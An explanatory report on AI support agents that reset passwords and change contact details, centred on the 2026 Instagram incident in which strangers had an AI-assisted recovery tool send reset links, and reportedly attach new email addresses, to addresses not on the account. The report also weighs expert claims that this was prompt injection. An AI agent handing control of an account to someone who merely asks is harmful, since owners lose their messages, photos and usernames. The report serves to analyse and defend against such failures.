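# Appealing and reversing what AI support agents do to user accounts

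## How accounts are recovered and changed, and the two errors that follow

An AI support agent is a language model that answers a company's customers and can act on their accounts through software tools. Large consumer platforms have begun using these agents to reset passwords, change contact details, and help people who cannot log in, which web forms and support staff used to do. Each of these tasks can transfer control of an account from one person to another. The agent can err by accepting a false claim, which gives a stranger access to the owner's messages and photographs, or by rejecting a true one, which leaves the owner locked out. In 2026, an AI-assisted recovery tool at Meta's Instagram gave strangers control of other people's accounts.

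Anyone affected by such a mistake needs a way to appeal it and a way to reverse it. An appeal is a request for someone to re-examine a decision about an account. A reversal restores the account, as far as possible, to its state before the wrong change. Both depend on the checks a company uses to decide who owns an account and on the database record those checks protect, and both the checks and the record are older than AI agents.

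### What counts as proof of ownership

A platform cannot see who is typing, so it decides who owns an account by comparing what the person can show now with the account's record. The record usually contains the password in scrambled form, a history of devices and places, and one or more contact points, which are the email addresses and phone numbers where the company sends codes, reset links and warnings. Many accounts also have two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a security key.

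People usually prove they own an account by entering its password. If they no longer have it, the company usually sends a code to a contact point on the account, such as an email address or phone number, and treats whoever enters the code as the owner. A known device can also serve as proof. On an iPhone or Mac where the owner has already signed in with 2FA, Apple displays login codes and allows critical changes such as a new password. These methods don't check a name or a face, but they show continuity, meaning that the person asking now controls something the owner controlled earlier.

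A face or an identity document can link a person to an account only if the account holds something to compare it with. Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* tells owners to save a short video of themselves in advance, because they cannot add one during a lockout. According to Gronberg and Forszt's *Introducing selfie for sign-in* (2026), Google guards against fake photos and deepfakes by matching the new video against the saved one and asking for simple movements as evidence that it is live. Meta does not require a saved video. According to its *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, software turns a video selfie or an ID photo into an embedding (a numerical description of the face) and compares it with embeddings of the photos on the profile. This cannot work if those photos show only a dog or a shopfront. A match usually takes about a minute. Without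 one, the case may go to manual review or Meta may ask for another proof.

Google's *Recovery Contacts* lets an owner nominate trusted friends or relatives who can help after a lockout. Android Authority's *Recovering your Google account after a hack* (2025) reported the option in October of that year. In Apple's version, the owner must reach the friend in person or by phone to get a code. The friend then helps judge whether the person asking is the owner, and should be able to recognise the owner's voice.

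All these proofs compare the present with an earlier record. So whoever can edit the record can decide what will count as proof tomorrow.

### A password reset and an email change, step by step

An ordinary password reset runs roughly like this:

1. Someone at the login page chooses "Forgot password?" and types a username, email address or phone number.
2. The server finds the account and offers to send a code or link to a contact point already on file.
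3. The server generates a random code, stores it with an expiry time and sends it.
4. The person opens the mailbox or text message and enters the code.
5. The server compares the two codes, checks the time and the number of attempts, and accepts a new password.
6. The server overwrites the old password and sends a notice of the change to the owner.

The whole procedure depends on step 2, where the person asking cannot choose a new destination for the code. A stranger who knows only the username therefore cannot recover the account.

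A change of email address usually starts from inside the account:

1. The logged-in user opens the settings and types a new address.
2. The server asks for fresh proof, perhaps the password or a code sent to the old address.
3. The server sends a confirmation code to the new address, and the user enters it.
4. The server replaces the old address in the record and writes to the old address to report the change.

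Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because the user types something in at both, but only step 2 connects the request to the existing owner. The code in step 3 shows only that the user can read mail at the new address, which a thief who supplied that address could also do.

If step 2 fails or is missing, the stranger can take over the account without deceiving anyone further. The stranger puts a new address on the account and requests an ordinary password reset, and the server correctly sends the code to the address on file. If the real owner then tries to reset the password, that code also goes to the stranger. Changing a contact point therefore amounts to changing the owner, even though the settings page lists it alongside the language and profile picture. The message to the old address may be the owner's only remaining way to recover the account. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US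 organisation that helps victims of identity theft, advises people with hacked Instagram accounts to look for this message because it may let them undo the change.

### Where the AI agent enters

In March 2026 Meta began a wide rollout of such an agent, the Meta AI support assistant, on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* lists password resets among the actions the assistant can take directly for users, first on Facebook and later on Instagram, and says it responds in under five seconds. Meta's product page adds changing contact information, setting up 2FA and helping users regain access. The user describes the problem in ordinary words, and the assistant gives information, guides the user through the steps or takes the action itself.

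Agents of this kind follow a common pattern. The language model reads the message ("I lost my old email, please use this one") and picks a tool from a list written by the company's engineers. It then produces a structured request containing the tool's name, the account and the new address. Ordinary program code receives that request and runs the tool, which changes the record, so the model never edits the database directly.

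A server-side check, a rule that ordinary program code enforces whatever the agent says or requests, can sit between the request and the change. A password tool may send a code to the contact point already on file and refuse to continue until the code comes back. The agent is then a friendlier way into the same six steps. But engineers can also build a tool that acts on the basis of the conversation, so that the model's reading of a chat replaces proof. The two designs can look identical to the user.

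Whether the user is logged in also matters. A logged-in user has already passed some check, though they might be a thief with a stolen phone. Logged-out users need help most, but the company knows least about them because they haven't yet passed any check. Meta opened the assistant to logged-in users worldwide and to logged-out users in "select cases" in the United States and Canada, with more countries to follow.

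### The recovery rules in the US standard

The most detailed public rules for recovering and changing accounts come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B, revision 4, 2025) set out how a provider should let people back into their accounts. NIST wrote them for people who use government information systems, so they do not bind Google or Meta, but they are still a useful yardstick.

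NIST recognises four classes of recovery method:

- **Saved recovery codes.** The provider issues a long random code when the account opens, and the owner keeps it offline, for example on paper. Each code works once.
- **Issued recovery codes.** The provider sends a code of at least six digits to a recovery address that it has already confirmed. The code expires after at most 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States.
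- **Recovery contacts.** The code goes to a trusted associate, with up to 24 extra hours for passing it on.
- **Repeated identity proofing.** The provider repeats the necessary parts of its original identity check and confirms that the result fits the existing account.

How much of this an owner must produce depends on how strong the normal login is. If the account opens with a single factor, the owner needs one valid recovery code, whether saved, issued or sent through a contact. At the middle level of assurance, roughly an account with 2FA, the owner must supply two codes from different methods, supply one code plus a working login factor such as the password, or repeat identity proofing if the provider did it before. An emailed code alone should therefore never reopen such an account. At the top level, if the original proofing was the strictest, in-person kind, the provider must compare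 the claimant's biometrics with those it collected then.

A provider can repeat identity proofing only if it has done it before, and for most consumer accounts it hasn't. Someone who opened an account with a nickname and a free email address, for example, never had their identity checked. The remaining NIST options for these users are recovery codes and recovery contacts.

The provider must also send a notice for every recovery. It has to support at least two notification addresses per account and write to every non-postal address on file, with clear instructions and contact details for a recipient who did not request the recovery. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the provider must also send a letter to the account's postal address, if there is one, because a thief who controls the first address will read the warning sent there.

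NIST lets providers add their own recovery method if they base it on a documented risk analysis. Its example is "interaction with a CSP agent" (CSP is its term for the provider). The text does not specify a human agent, so the clause could cover AI agents. Given the rules above, though, it looks narrow, because an account without identity proofing still requires a code or a recovery contact, however persuasive the conversation was.

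### What the large platforms accept

The recovery methods on the four companies' own help pages depart from that list to varying degrees. Google's *Set up recovery options* comes closest, with a recovery phone, email and contacts, although Google also considers whether the device and location look familiar. Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in* relies on hardware the owner already has. As a fallback, Microsoft uses a long questionnaire about the account's history, which would count under the NIST rules only as the provider's own method.

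| Platform | Codes and devices | Face, documents, knowledge | Trusted friend | If these fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Recovery phone or email; familiar device and location | Selfie video saved in advance | Yes | More attempts, then a new account |
| Apple | Trusted device or phone number; account email; optional recovery key or security keys | Security code of the payment card on file | Yes | A wait of "several days or more" |
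| Microsoft | Verification email or phone; familiar device and location | Old passwords, exact email subject lines, contacts, Xbox hardware ID | Not listed | Two form attempts a day; no help if 2FA is on and every method is gone |
| Meta | Trusted device and familiar location; 2FA code | Selfie video; identity document | Two friends, on Instagram | Manual review or another proof |

Besides government photo ID, Meta's examples of documents include student cards, library cards, diplomas and loyalty cards. A loyalty card is easy to get in any name, so its value as proof of identity depends entirely on what else the company requires with it.

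Microsoft forbids its human support agents to send password reset links or to access or change account details, while Meta has given its AI assistant these powers. Nobody can talk a Microsoft agent into handing over an account if the agent has no way to do it. But the rule also means that an owner with 2FA who has lost every alternative method gets no help, according to Microsoft's help page.

### Hijacks and lockouts

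A recovery system can make two errors: a hijack, in which an impostor gains control of an account, and a lockout, in which the rightful owner is refused or loses access, whether through a failed recovery or a mistaken ban. A hijack normally causes a lockout too, because the impostor changes the password.

An invented example shows the trade-off between the two errors. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 recovery requests, of which 10,000 (1%) come from impostors and 990,000 come from owners.

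Suppose 990,000 owners and 10,000 impostors try to recover accounts. A lenient check passes 95% of owners and 2% of impostors, so it locks out 49,500 owners and lets impostors hijack 200 accounts. A strict check passes 85% of owners and 0.2% of impostors, so it locks out 148,500 owners and lets impostors hijack 20 accounts.

The strict check prevents 180 hijacks but causes 99,000 additional lockouts, or 550 for each hijack prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. It surely isn't for a forgotten gaming profile, but it may be for an account that holds someone's business or gives access to their bank account. It also depends on what share of requests come from impostors, so a check that is far too strict in a quiet month may be about right during an attack. If impostors make up 10% of requests instead of 1%, the strict check prevents 1,800 hijacks and causes 90,000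 additional lockouts, or 50 for each hijack prevented.

The trade-off between lockouts and hijacks is most rigid when a company moves the threshold on the same evidence. Additional proofs can ease it, but the result depends heavily on how the company combines them. Suppose two proofs each pass 95% of owners and 2% of impostors, and fail independently. In the example, requiring both causes 96,525 lockouts and 4 hijacks, while accepting either causes 2,475 lockouts and 396 hijacks. The NIST rule for accounts with 2FA mostly requires combinations. A menu of alternatives with "try another way" at the bottom accepts any one proof, so each proof on it gives an impostor another way in. Independence is also a generous assumption, because a thief with an unlocked phone has the text messages, the mailbox and the familiar device all at once.

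Repeated attempts further complicate the calculation. Google sets no limit on recovery attempts, and Microsoft allows two a day for as long as the user likes, according to *Account recovery unsuccessful*. Some of the 49,500 would therefore get in eventually, but persistent impostors also get more chances.

Companies settle the trade-off differently, and some openly accept permanent lockout. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, cites the discussion site Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the 2FA devices and the backup codes loses the account "without recourse". IDPro says this may well be right, depending on the threats a service faces. Apple lets individual owners choose stricter recovery rules. To recover the account without a trusted device, an owner who has set up a recovery key needs both the key and a code sent to the trusted phone number.

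The real rates are harder to determine. Meta reported in December 2025 that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year, and that the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. Meta gave no starting point, and a relative rise of 30% could mean a move from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. It also didn't report how many of the successful recoveries went to the wrong person, so the rise could come from better checks or from laxer ones.

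### Access, undoing and explanation

People harmed by either error tend to say they want their account back. That can mean several things, and a company may provide one without the others.

Restoring access is the most urgent step, and after a mistaken ban or a refused recovery it may be all the owner needs. It is rarely enough after a hijack, because the impostor may have added a contact point, removed the owner's phone number, deleted posts or written to the owner's friends, and a new password reverses none of that. Undoing these changes means going through the record and restoring what was there. Some effects cannot be reversed, such as a stranger having read a message.

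In an April post on a Microsoft question-and-answer forum, Balaji VG (2026) describes regaining access to an account through the recovery form, only to find that the hacker's email address would stay on it for another month. The user asked why the hacker had been able to remove the owner's email and phone without waiting. This is one person's account, but it fits Microsoft's published rule. *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?* describes a 30-day hold period between the request for a change and its full effect, during which the old verification method still works. The rule is meant to protect owners from thieves who remove their details, but in this case it kept the thief's email address on the account.

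The third thing is an explanation, and companies give little of it. When a recovery attempt fails, Google tells the user that it could not verify that the account belongs to them, according to its *Tips to complete account recovery steps*. Companies have a good reason to be vague at that point, because a precise answer ("the phone number was right, the device was not") would help an impostor as much as an honest owner. That reason is much weaker once the owner has proved ownership and regained access. The owner then needs to know what changed, when, and based on what proof. If the company let an AI agent make the change, it needs a log of the agent's requests and the server's checks to answer those questions.

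## How Instagram's AI-assisted recovery tool gave accounts to strangers in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Meta notified US state attorneys general that strangers had used an Instagram recovery tool to reset other people's passwords. The copy it sent to Nebraska, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), is short but is the fullest official explanation of the failure. Journalists, outside security experts and Meta's internal documents contradict parts of it or add to it, and the main dispute is over the AI agent's role.

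### The check that failed

Meta's High Touch Support was an AI-assisted system that let people locked out of Instagram request a password reset link by email. The server should have rejected the request if the address the person gave differed from the one on the account. Because of what Meta calls "a bug in a separate code path", the server did not check this properly and sent the link to whatever address the person had given. Anyone who opened the link could set a new password, then log in if the account had no two-factor authentication.

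Unlike an ordinary password reset, High Touch Support let people enter the email address that would receive the link. The only safeguard against someone who knew just the username was a check that this address matched the one on the account. Letting people enter an address didn't help owners who had lost access to their old mailbox, because the server was supposed to reject any other address. If the tool had accepted only a username and had the server look up the address, there would have been no check that could fail.

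Krebs on Security (2026) and 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* report that the assistant attached a new email address to the account, whereas Meta's letter mentions only a link sent to the wrong place. The difference matters to the owner because, unlike a single misdirected link, a new address remains dangerous until someone removes it. Meta later advised affected users to check their settings for changed email addresses and phone numbers, so it evidently thought some hijackers might have changed them, either through the assistant or after logging in.

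### When it began and when it stopped

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Meta begins the global rollout of its AI support assistant |
| 17 April | First abuse, by Meta's reckoning |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the flaw; instructions for exploiting it spread on Telegram |
| 1 June | 404 Media publishes the first report; Meta says it has resolved the issue |
| 2 June | More users report losing their accounts |
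| 5 June | Meta writes to state attorneys general |
| 12 June | Date of Meta's notice to affected users |

The 17 April start date comes from Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), but the hijacks may have begun earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March. A New York Times article by Mike Isaac and Eli Tan gives the start as May in its text and March in a picture caption. These dates can be reconciled, because people may discuss a flaw for weeks before anyone uses it. But if the hijacks began in March, Meta's notices, which cover 17 April to 31 May, left out the first victims.

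Even by Meta's own dates, the company took more than six weeks to notice the problem. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) contrasted that delay with Meta's assurance in March that it was "rigorously testing" its new AI systems. A simple test for this fault would have been to request a reset link at an address that was not on the account and check whether the server refused.

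The end date is also less certain than Meta's first statements suggested. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the issue was resolved. The next day, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority reports that Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, was among those who said their usernames had been stolen.

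Stone probably used "resolved" to mean that Meta had closed the route. In its letter of 5 June, Meta said it had disabled the tool and removed the faulty code path from live use, and promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back. It did not say it had fixed the bug until its notice of 12 June. Closing the route should have stopped new hijacks through it. Some of the later complaints may have come from owners who discovered an earlier hijack late, but Meta has not published the records needed to check this.

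### How many accounts

Meta's total for the incident is 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine and 37 in Nebraska. It counted users who had their password reset through the tool, had no 2FA, and whose accounts an unauthorised party had "likely accessed". Meta calls the figure an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of those resets. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* also notes that the true number could be smaller. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the this week in security article that broke the news of the filing, incorrectly presents the maximum as a minimum by giving the figure as "at least" 20,225.

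The 20,225 hijacks over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May average about 460 a day. They were probably not spread evenly, since the instructions circulated widely only at the end.

Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report that internal Meta documents put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, of which hackers breached 20,000. They also report that more than 3,500 accounts had their usernames taken over and changed. The 20,000 figure fits Meta's public total. It is unclear what happened to the other 14,000 or so accounts. Strangers may have reset some of the passwords but been stopped by 2FA, so the owners kept their accounts but their old passwords no longer worked. In other cases, nobody may have used the reset link.

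The username changes suggest that the hackers wanted names to sell. Short or common Instagram names have a resale market, and the hackers claimed the ones they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. If all 3,500 changed usernames belonged to breached accounts, more than one in six hijacks ended with the owner losing the name.

Reports of the incident usually lead with the Obama White House's dormant Instagram account, where pro-Iranian messages appeared. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the account but disputed that they used this method. ProPakistani's *Major AI Chatbot Security Flaw Let Hackers Take Over Instagram Accounts* (2026) reproduces a post in which Stone called a claim about world leaders "totally false". Isaac and Tan nevertheless attribute the takeover to the flaw. The evidence is better for two other victims they found in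 the internal documents: the home security company SimpliSafe and a senior US Space Force official.

### Whether the AI agent was at fault

Meta says the AI agent did what it was built to do. The letter says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed, "but it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Outside experts put the blame closer to the agent. Several told Reuters that this was prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that makes a language model act against its operator's instructions, according to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, told the Guardian the same, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника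 Meta* (2026). Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters it was "a foundational architecture failure", because Meta had given the model privileged actions without privileged access controls.

Prompt injection is the weaker of these diagnoses, at least on the public facts. According to 404 Media's headline, the hackers simply asked. Persuasion matters when a model has been instructed to refuse something and an attacker persuades it to comply, but Meta has not published its model's instructions. If the letter is accurate, the model passed the request along and the server was supposed to reject it, so the wording of the request made no difference. An honest owner who mistyped their email address could have sent a working reset link to a stranger.

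Westnedge's criticism holds up better, and it is largely compatible with Meta's version of events. The letter comes very close to describing an action that can transfer an account with no working check on who may trigger it. Westnedge and Meta disagree about what counts as part of the tool. Meta treats the model as separate from the email comparison and holds that the model worked. Users encountered the two as a single service, and that service gave away accounts. "Functioned as intended" may be true of the model, but it is a poor description of account recovery at Instagram that spring.

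Neither side has shown how much the AI agent increased the risk. The letter doesn't give the date the bug was introduced or indicate whether an ordinary web form could have reached the same faulty code. If only the chat could reach it, launching the chat exposed the bug; otherwise, the chat was just the route hackers happened to find. The first abuse Meta recorded came 29 days after the global rollout, which is consistent with the launch having exposed the bug but doesn't prove it.

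Some of the experts were making a broader point about AI agents. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers who used to target people now target agents. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as open to trickery. Both may well be right, but this incident is weak evidence for their claims because it didn't take much trickery.

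### Whether two-factor authentication held

Meta said in its letter that a stranger with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled 2FA. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released a video of the method also said it failed on every account with 2FA. The site concluded that even a code sent by text message would probably have blocked the method.

Two press reports from early June suggest otherwise. Engadget, citing unnamed security researchers, wrote that the tool exposed even accounts protected by two-factor authentication (2FA). Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let the hackers complete 2FA.

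The first version is more credible, because people advertising stolen usernames had good reason to exaggerate what their method could do, yet they disclosed its limit. The contrary reports may also come from mistaking the one-time code that the system sent to the new email address for a second factor. That code did not show that the person who supplied the address owned the account.

Meta's total of 20,225 accounts cannot show whether anyone got past two-factor authentication, because Meta counted only accounts without it.

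### What Meta switched off

Meta told the attorneys general that it had disabled the AI-assisted support tool on the day it identified the exploitation. But Isaac and Tan saw internal documents that record a decision "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, which Meta called "IG Forgot Password Chat", while "all other entrypoints" stayed available.

Both can be true if High Touch Support, or the part of it that hackers could reach, was that one experiment. The letter does refer to a faulty check in "the Instagram recovery entry point", in the singular. If so, Meta closed one entry point to its AI support system and left the others open, and this week in security overstated this by reporting that Meta had disabled "the AI chatbot". But Meta has not publicly explained how the two names relate. Someone who read only the letter could easily think that AI-assisted account support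 had stopped until the repair was finished, but according to the internal documents most of it kept running.

Meta also promised a "comprehensive review" of similar recovery flows on its other platforms. It kept the remaining entry points available, accepting the risk that one of them had the same fault.

### The clean-up

Meta began the reversal by cancelling every outstanding reset link that the faulty path had produced. This protected owners whose links nobody had opened yet, but not those whose passwords a stranger had already changed.

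Meta set up a mandatory security checkpoint for all potentially affected accounts, including those whose owners had used the tool honestly. Users had to authenticate again before they could use their accounts, and then set a new password. If the checkpoint had sent a code to a contact point that the hijacker had replaced, the hijacker could have regained access. Meta says only that users had to re-authenticate through "secure, verified channels". Stone said that some people might receive password reset notifications and that others might have to answer security questions at login, according to Android Authority.

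Meta warned users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that the stranger might also have reached a connected Facebook or Threads account. It said it had sent emails to secure affected Facebook accounts and in-app notifications to verify the owners of affected Threads accounts. Users who had received neither could assume their connected accounts were safe.

That notice is dated 12 June, and Meta's entry in Maine gives 19 June as the date for telling users. Some victims had already received a security alert around the start of the month, but an owner who lost an account on 17 April waited at least eight weeks for an explanation. The notice gave everybody the same six-week window, with no details of when a stranger had got into their account or what had been changed. It left users to check their own login activity and settings for changes, and provided an email address for questions.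 Meta offered no identity theft protection, according to the Maine Attorney General.

Resetting an account could not undo every loss, because a stranger with access could read direct messages, see the owner's date of birth, email address and phone number, and copy photographs. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, had been accessed, so it could not tell owners whether a particular conversation was still private. People who had written to those owners face the same uncertainty, but the count of 20,225 includes only account holders.

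Usernames are different because a platform can in principle return one to its former owner. Neither the letter nor the notice mentions doing this, although Meta's documents recorded more than 3,500 username changes. An owner could therefore complete every step in the notice and still not recover the username the hijacker wanted.

### Who could get help

Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, found that someone else had changed her Instagram password. She told Reuters that reinstating her account took about 5 to 10 minutes.

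Other users whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they could not escalate the problem to a human. One person wrote on X that they had not received the help they needed after a hack, according to HuffPost Greece's *Instagram*, which relays BBC reporting. The BBC asked Meta whether it had human support staff for such cases.

Reuters did not report how Wong recovered her account. She may have received special treatment, since she was a well-known researcher posting publicly about the flaw and Stone replied to her posts, but an automated route may also have worked for her as designed. Her case does show that Meta could restore a hijacked account within minutes once it had accepted who the owner was. The other owners lacked a way to get Meta to decide who owned their accounts, and the assistant meant to help with that had just failed.

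Users had sued Meta over hacked accounts before the assistant existed, in *Isgur v. Meta* in September 2024. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Meta did nothing to help people who lost their accounts to hackers, because layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 had gutted its customer support team. These allegations concern earlier hacks, but if they are true, the shortage of human help began before this incident.

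### Events after June 2026

Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of High Touch Support. The only sign of one is a September article in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, which reported that the same function was due to reach more countries. Meta had already promised such an expansion in March, so the article may reflect the old plan rather than a new decision.

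As of late November 2026, there is also no known lawsuit over this incident, and no known finding about it by a US or Irish regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) supervises Meta under EU privacy law. The lack of an Irish finding so far means little, because the commission can take years to reach one. It received two breach reports about a health service's paper records in October and November 2023, opened an inquiry in May 2024 and decided it in August 2026. On that timetable, an inquiry into the Instagram incident might not have started yet.

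Infobae's *Cómo recuperar una cuenta de Instagram hackeada* (2026), published on 29 November, draws on Meta's help pages to describe several ways people can still recover a lost Instagram account. If a hijacker has changed the email address, the owner can undo the change through the "secure my account" link in the warning Instagram sends. Owners who can no longer use any of the contact details on file can use a phone to ask for help, giving a new, secure email address for the reply. If the account has photographs of them, they record a video selfie. If it has none, an automatic message asks for the email address or phone number they signed up with and the type of device they used.

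Once Meta approves a video selfie, Instagram still sends a password reset link to a new address that was never on the account. It now relies on the selfie check to verify that the person asking is the owner. Some route of this kind is unavoidable for people who have lost access to all the contact details on file.

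## The case for letting AI agents handle account problems from start to finish

There is a serious argument for Meta's choice to keep most of its AI-assisted support running after the Instagram hijacks. Facebook and Instagram have billions of free accounts, and for years many users who lost one had nobody to ask for help. An AI agent can answer many of them at once, at any hour. People who want agents to handle account problems from start to finish compare them with the help users could get before, which was often just a help page.

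### Slow support and the arithmetic of scale

In March 2024, 41 US attorneys general wrote to Meta about scammers who took over accounts and locked out the owners (National Association of Attorneys General, *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call On Meta*, 2024). They opened the letter by reporting a "dramatic and persistent spike in complaints" (quoted by the blogger Dissent in *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*, 2024). People presumably complain to a state government about a social media login only after the company has failed them. Meta conceded in December 2025 that its support "hasn't always met expectations".

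A platform might hesitate to hire enough staff to handle every account problem. Suppose it has 3 billion accounts, one owner in ten needs help each year, and each case takes a staff member ten minutes. That comes to 50 million hours of work, or about 33,000 full-time staff at 1,500 hours each. If only one owner in a hundred needs help, about 3,300 staff would be enough, and a company as rich as Meta could plainly afford them. So the argument from scale depends heavily on how many people ask for help, and Meta hasn't given that number in its announcements.

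*‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the US phone company T-Mobile's AI handles more than 200,000 conversations a day. If each took five minutes, handling them would take about 2,800 people spending six hours a day on the phone. T-Mobile had roughly 75,000 US employees at the end of 2025, so it could staff those conversations with people. For a company whose customers pay every month, AI support looks more like a saving than a necessity. The argument that AI support is necessary is stronger for free accounts.

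Speed also matters to the owner, because a hijacker can use any delay to read the owner's messages and write to their friends. The hijacking may well happen at night. Meta offers its assistant around the clock, in every language that Facebook and Instagram support, which would be very hard to match with human staff.

The companies add that most requests are routine, which is probably true but helps their case less than it seems to. Someone who has forgotten a password but can still open the mailbox on file doesn't need an AI agent, because the ordinary reset has worked without one for years, though an agent can save them from hunting through menus. The people who most need help have lost access to every email address and phone number on file, and their requests are the least routine.

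### What Meta's assistant does

Meta (2026) describes the assistant as a tool for resolving account problems "from start to finish". On Facebook, it can adjust privacy and profile settings and report a scam or an impersonator, as well as handle passwords and contact details. Meta planned to add these actions to Instagram later, so in March logged-in Instagram users could expect only advice.

High Touch Support, the tool used in the hijacks, may have been part of Meta's limited rollout to people who could not log in. An Instagram user could easily have read the announcement without realizing that an AI-assisted tool might already be sending Instagram password reset links.

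Meta's assistant mostly advises on appeals. It explains why Meta removed a post, describes the options for appeal and tracks the case, and a screenshot on Meta's product page shows an option to request a review. Meta does not list deciding appeals among the assistant's tasks. It says people will continue to play "a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gives appeals against disabled accounts as an example. The assistant is therefore much closer to handling a password reset from start to finish than a mistaken ban.

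"A key role" does not rule out automation, and Meta had already mentioned AI assistance for "eligible cases" in appeals. Automated corrections can be fast. On 17 October 2026, Meta's systems wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, during a day of nationwide rallies. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Blames Claude AI for No Kings Instagram Ban*, Meta said an automated review found the mistake about an hour later and restored the account.

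The automated review made the page visible again quickly, but the organisers said they did not regain full administrative access until 5:33 pm Eastern time. Meta changed its explanation the next day, after its engineers had investigated. This was a famous account on a day of national attention, so the case is a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary user would get an account back.

### What Meta's numbers can support

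Meta says the assistant typically replies in under five seconds, though recovering an account may take much longer. Meta measures this against searching a help centre or outside websites, so the figure doesn't show how the assistant compares with trained staff. Meta also reports that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but it doesn't say how many gave feedback or whether they got their accounts back.

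On 4 December 2025, Meta reported that new hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide and that successful recoveries had risen by more than 30%, in relative terms, in the United States and Canada. Meta was still testing the assistant on Facebook at the time, so we can learn almost nothing about the assistant from these figures. Meta attributes the improvements to a wider set of changes, including software that blocks suspicious logins, better recognition of familiar devices, clearer alerts and the option of a selfie video.

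Without a starting rate, the rise in recoveries doesn't show how many owners still fail. If 1,000,000 owners try to recover hacked accounts, 740,000 stay locked out when the success rate rises from 20% to 26%, and 90,000 when it rises from 70% to 91%.

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a rate that grew by more than 30% must have started below 77%. Before the improvement, at least 23 in every 100 recovery attempts Meta counted in the two countries failed.

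The 30% fall in hacks is also hard to judge without the starting total, which could help Meta's case. Hijackers took at most 20,225 accounts through the Instagram flaw. A 30% fall would prevent more hacks than that each year if the starting total was above about 67,000, which seems likely for two apps of this size. A defender could then fairly say that AI had protected more accounts than hijackers took through the flaw. But that AI mostly monitored logins, and its success doesn't show that a different AI system should be able to change passwords and contact points.

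Meta claimed that AI had helped it disable fewer accounts by mistake, but gave no number. Ammon News' *Meta centralizes Facebook and Instagram support, tests AI support assistant* disputed the claim when Meta made it.

### AI agents at phone companies

Phone companies have also given AI agents some power over customer records, though the examples they advertise are fairly minor. In a video from the consultancy BCG, a speaker presenting Verizon's assistant says it can explain why a bill went up and set up roaming for a trip to Italy. If it can't solve a problem, it passes the customer to a human agent. The speaker calls this "unlikely" but doesn't say how often it happens.

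T-Mobile announced a more ambitious plan. According to WhistleOut, its IntentCX system was to connect to the company's transaction systems and change plans or activate features for customers. T-Mobile describes a smaller role for the AI assistant in its T-Life app, which compares plans, finds promotions and helps with phone upgrades. The company lists plan changes separately, among the app's self-service tools. Shibu reports that voice AI now answers about half of T-Mobile's customer service calls, while human staff concentrate on complex or emotionally sensitive cases.

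The Dutch operator KPN has been developing a voice agent to handle customer calls from start to finish. McKinsey's *Telcos’ AI inflection point* describes how the team started from call volumes and transcripts, divided the calls into narrow types, such as a dead phone line, a defective router or a roaming problem, and assessed which types an agent could feasibly handle. This approach is more careful than Meta's claim about "nearly any support issue", because it leaves open whether some types of call should stay with people.

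None of these tasks gives an account to a stranger. If an agent sets up roaming by mistake, the customer can switch it off and the company can refund the charge. But phone companies also control customers' numbers, which is much more sensitive because whoever takes over a number receives the login codes that other companies send to it. Success with roaming and router problems is weak evidence that an AI agent can be trusted with control of phone numbers.

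T-Mobile's rules for its human staff are better evidence for letting AI agents do this work. The company's guide *Account verification* requires two factors, such as the account PIN and a one-time PIN. An account PIN already typed into the automated phone menu counts as one factor. If the caller can supply only one, staff cannot verify the account. The employee therefore has little to judge, and a machine may have done part of the checking before the employee picks up. An AI agent bound by the same rule would not obviously be less safe, although the guide doesn't show what T-Mobile's voice agent requires.

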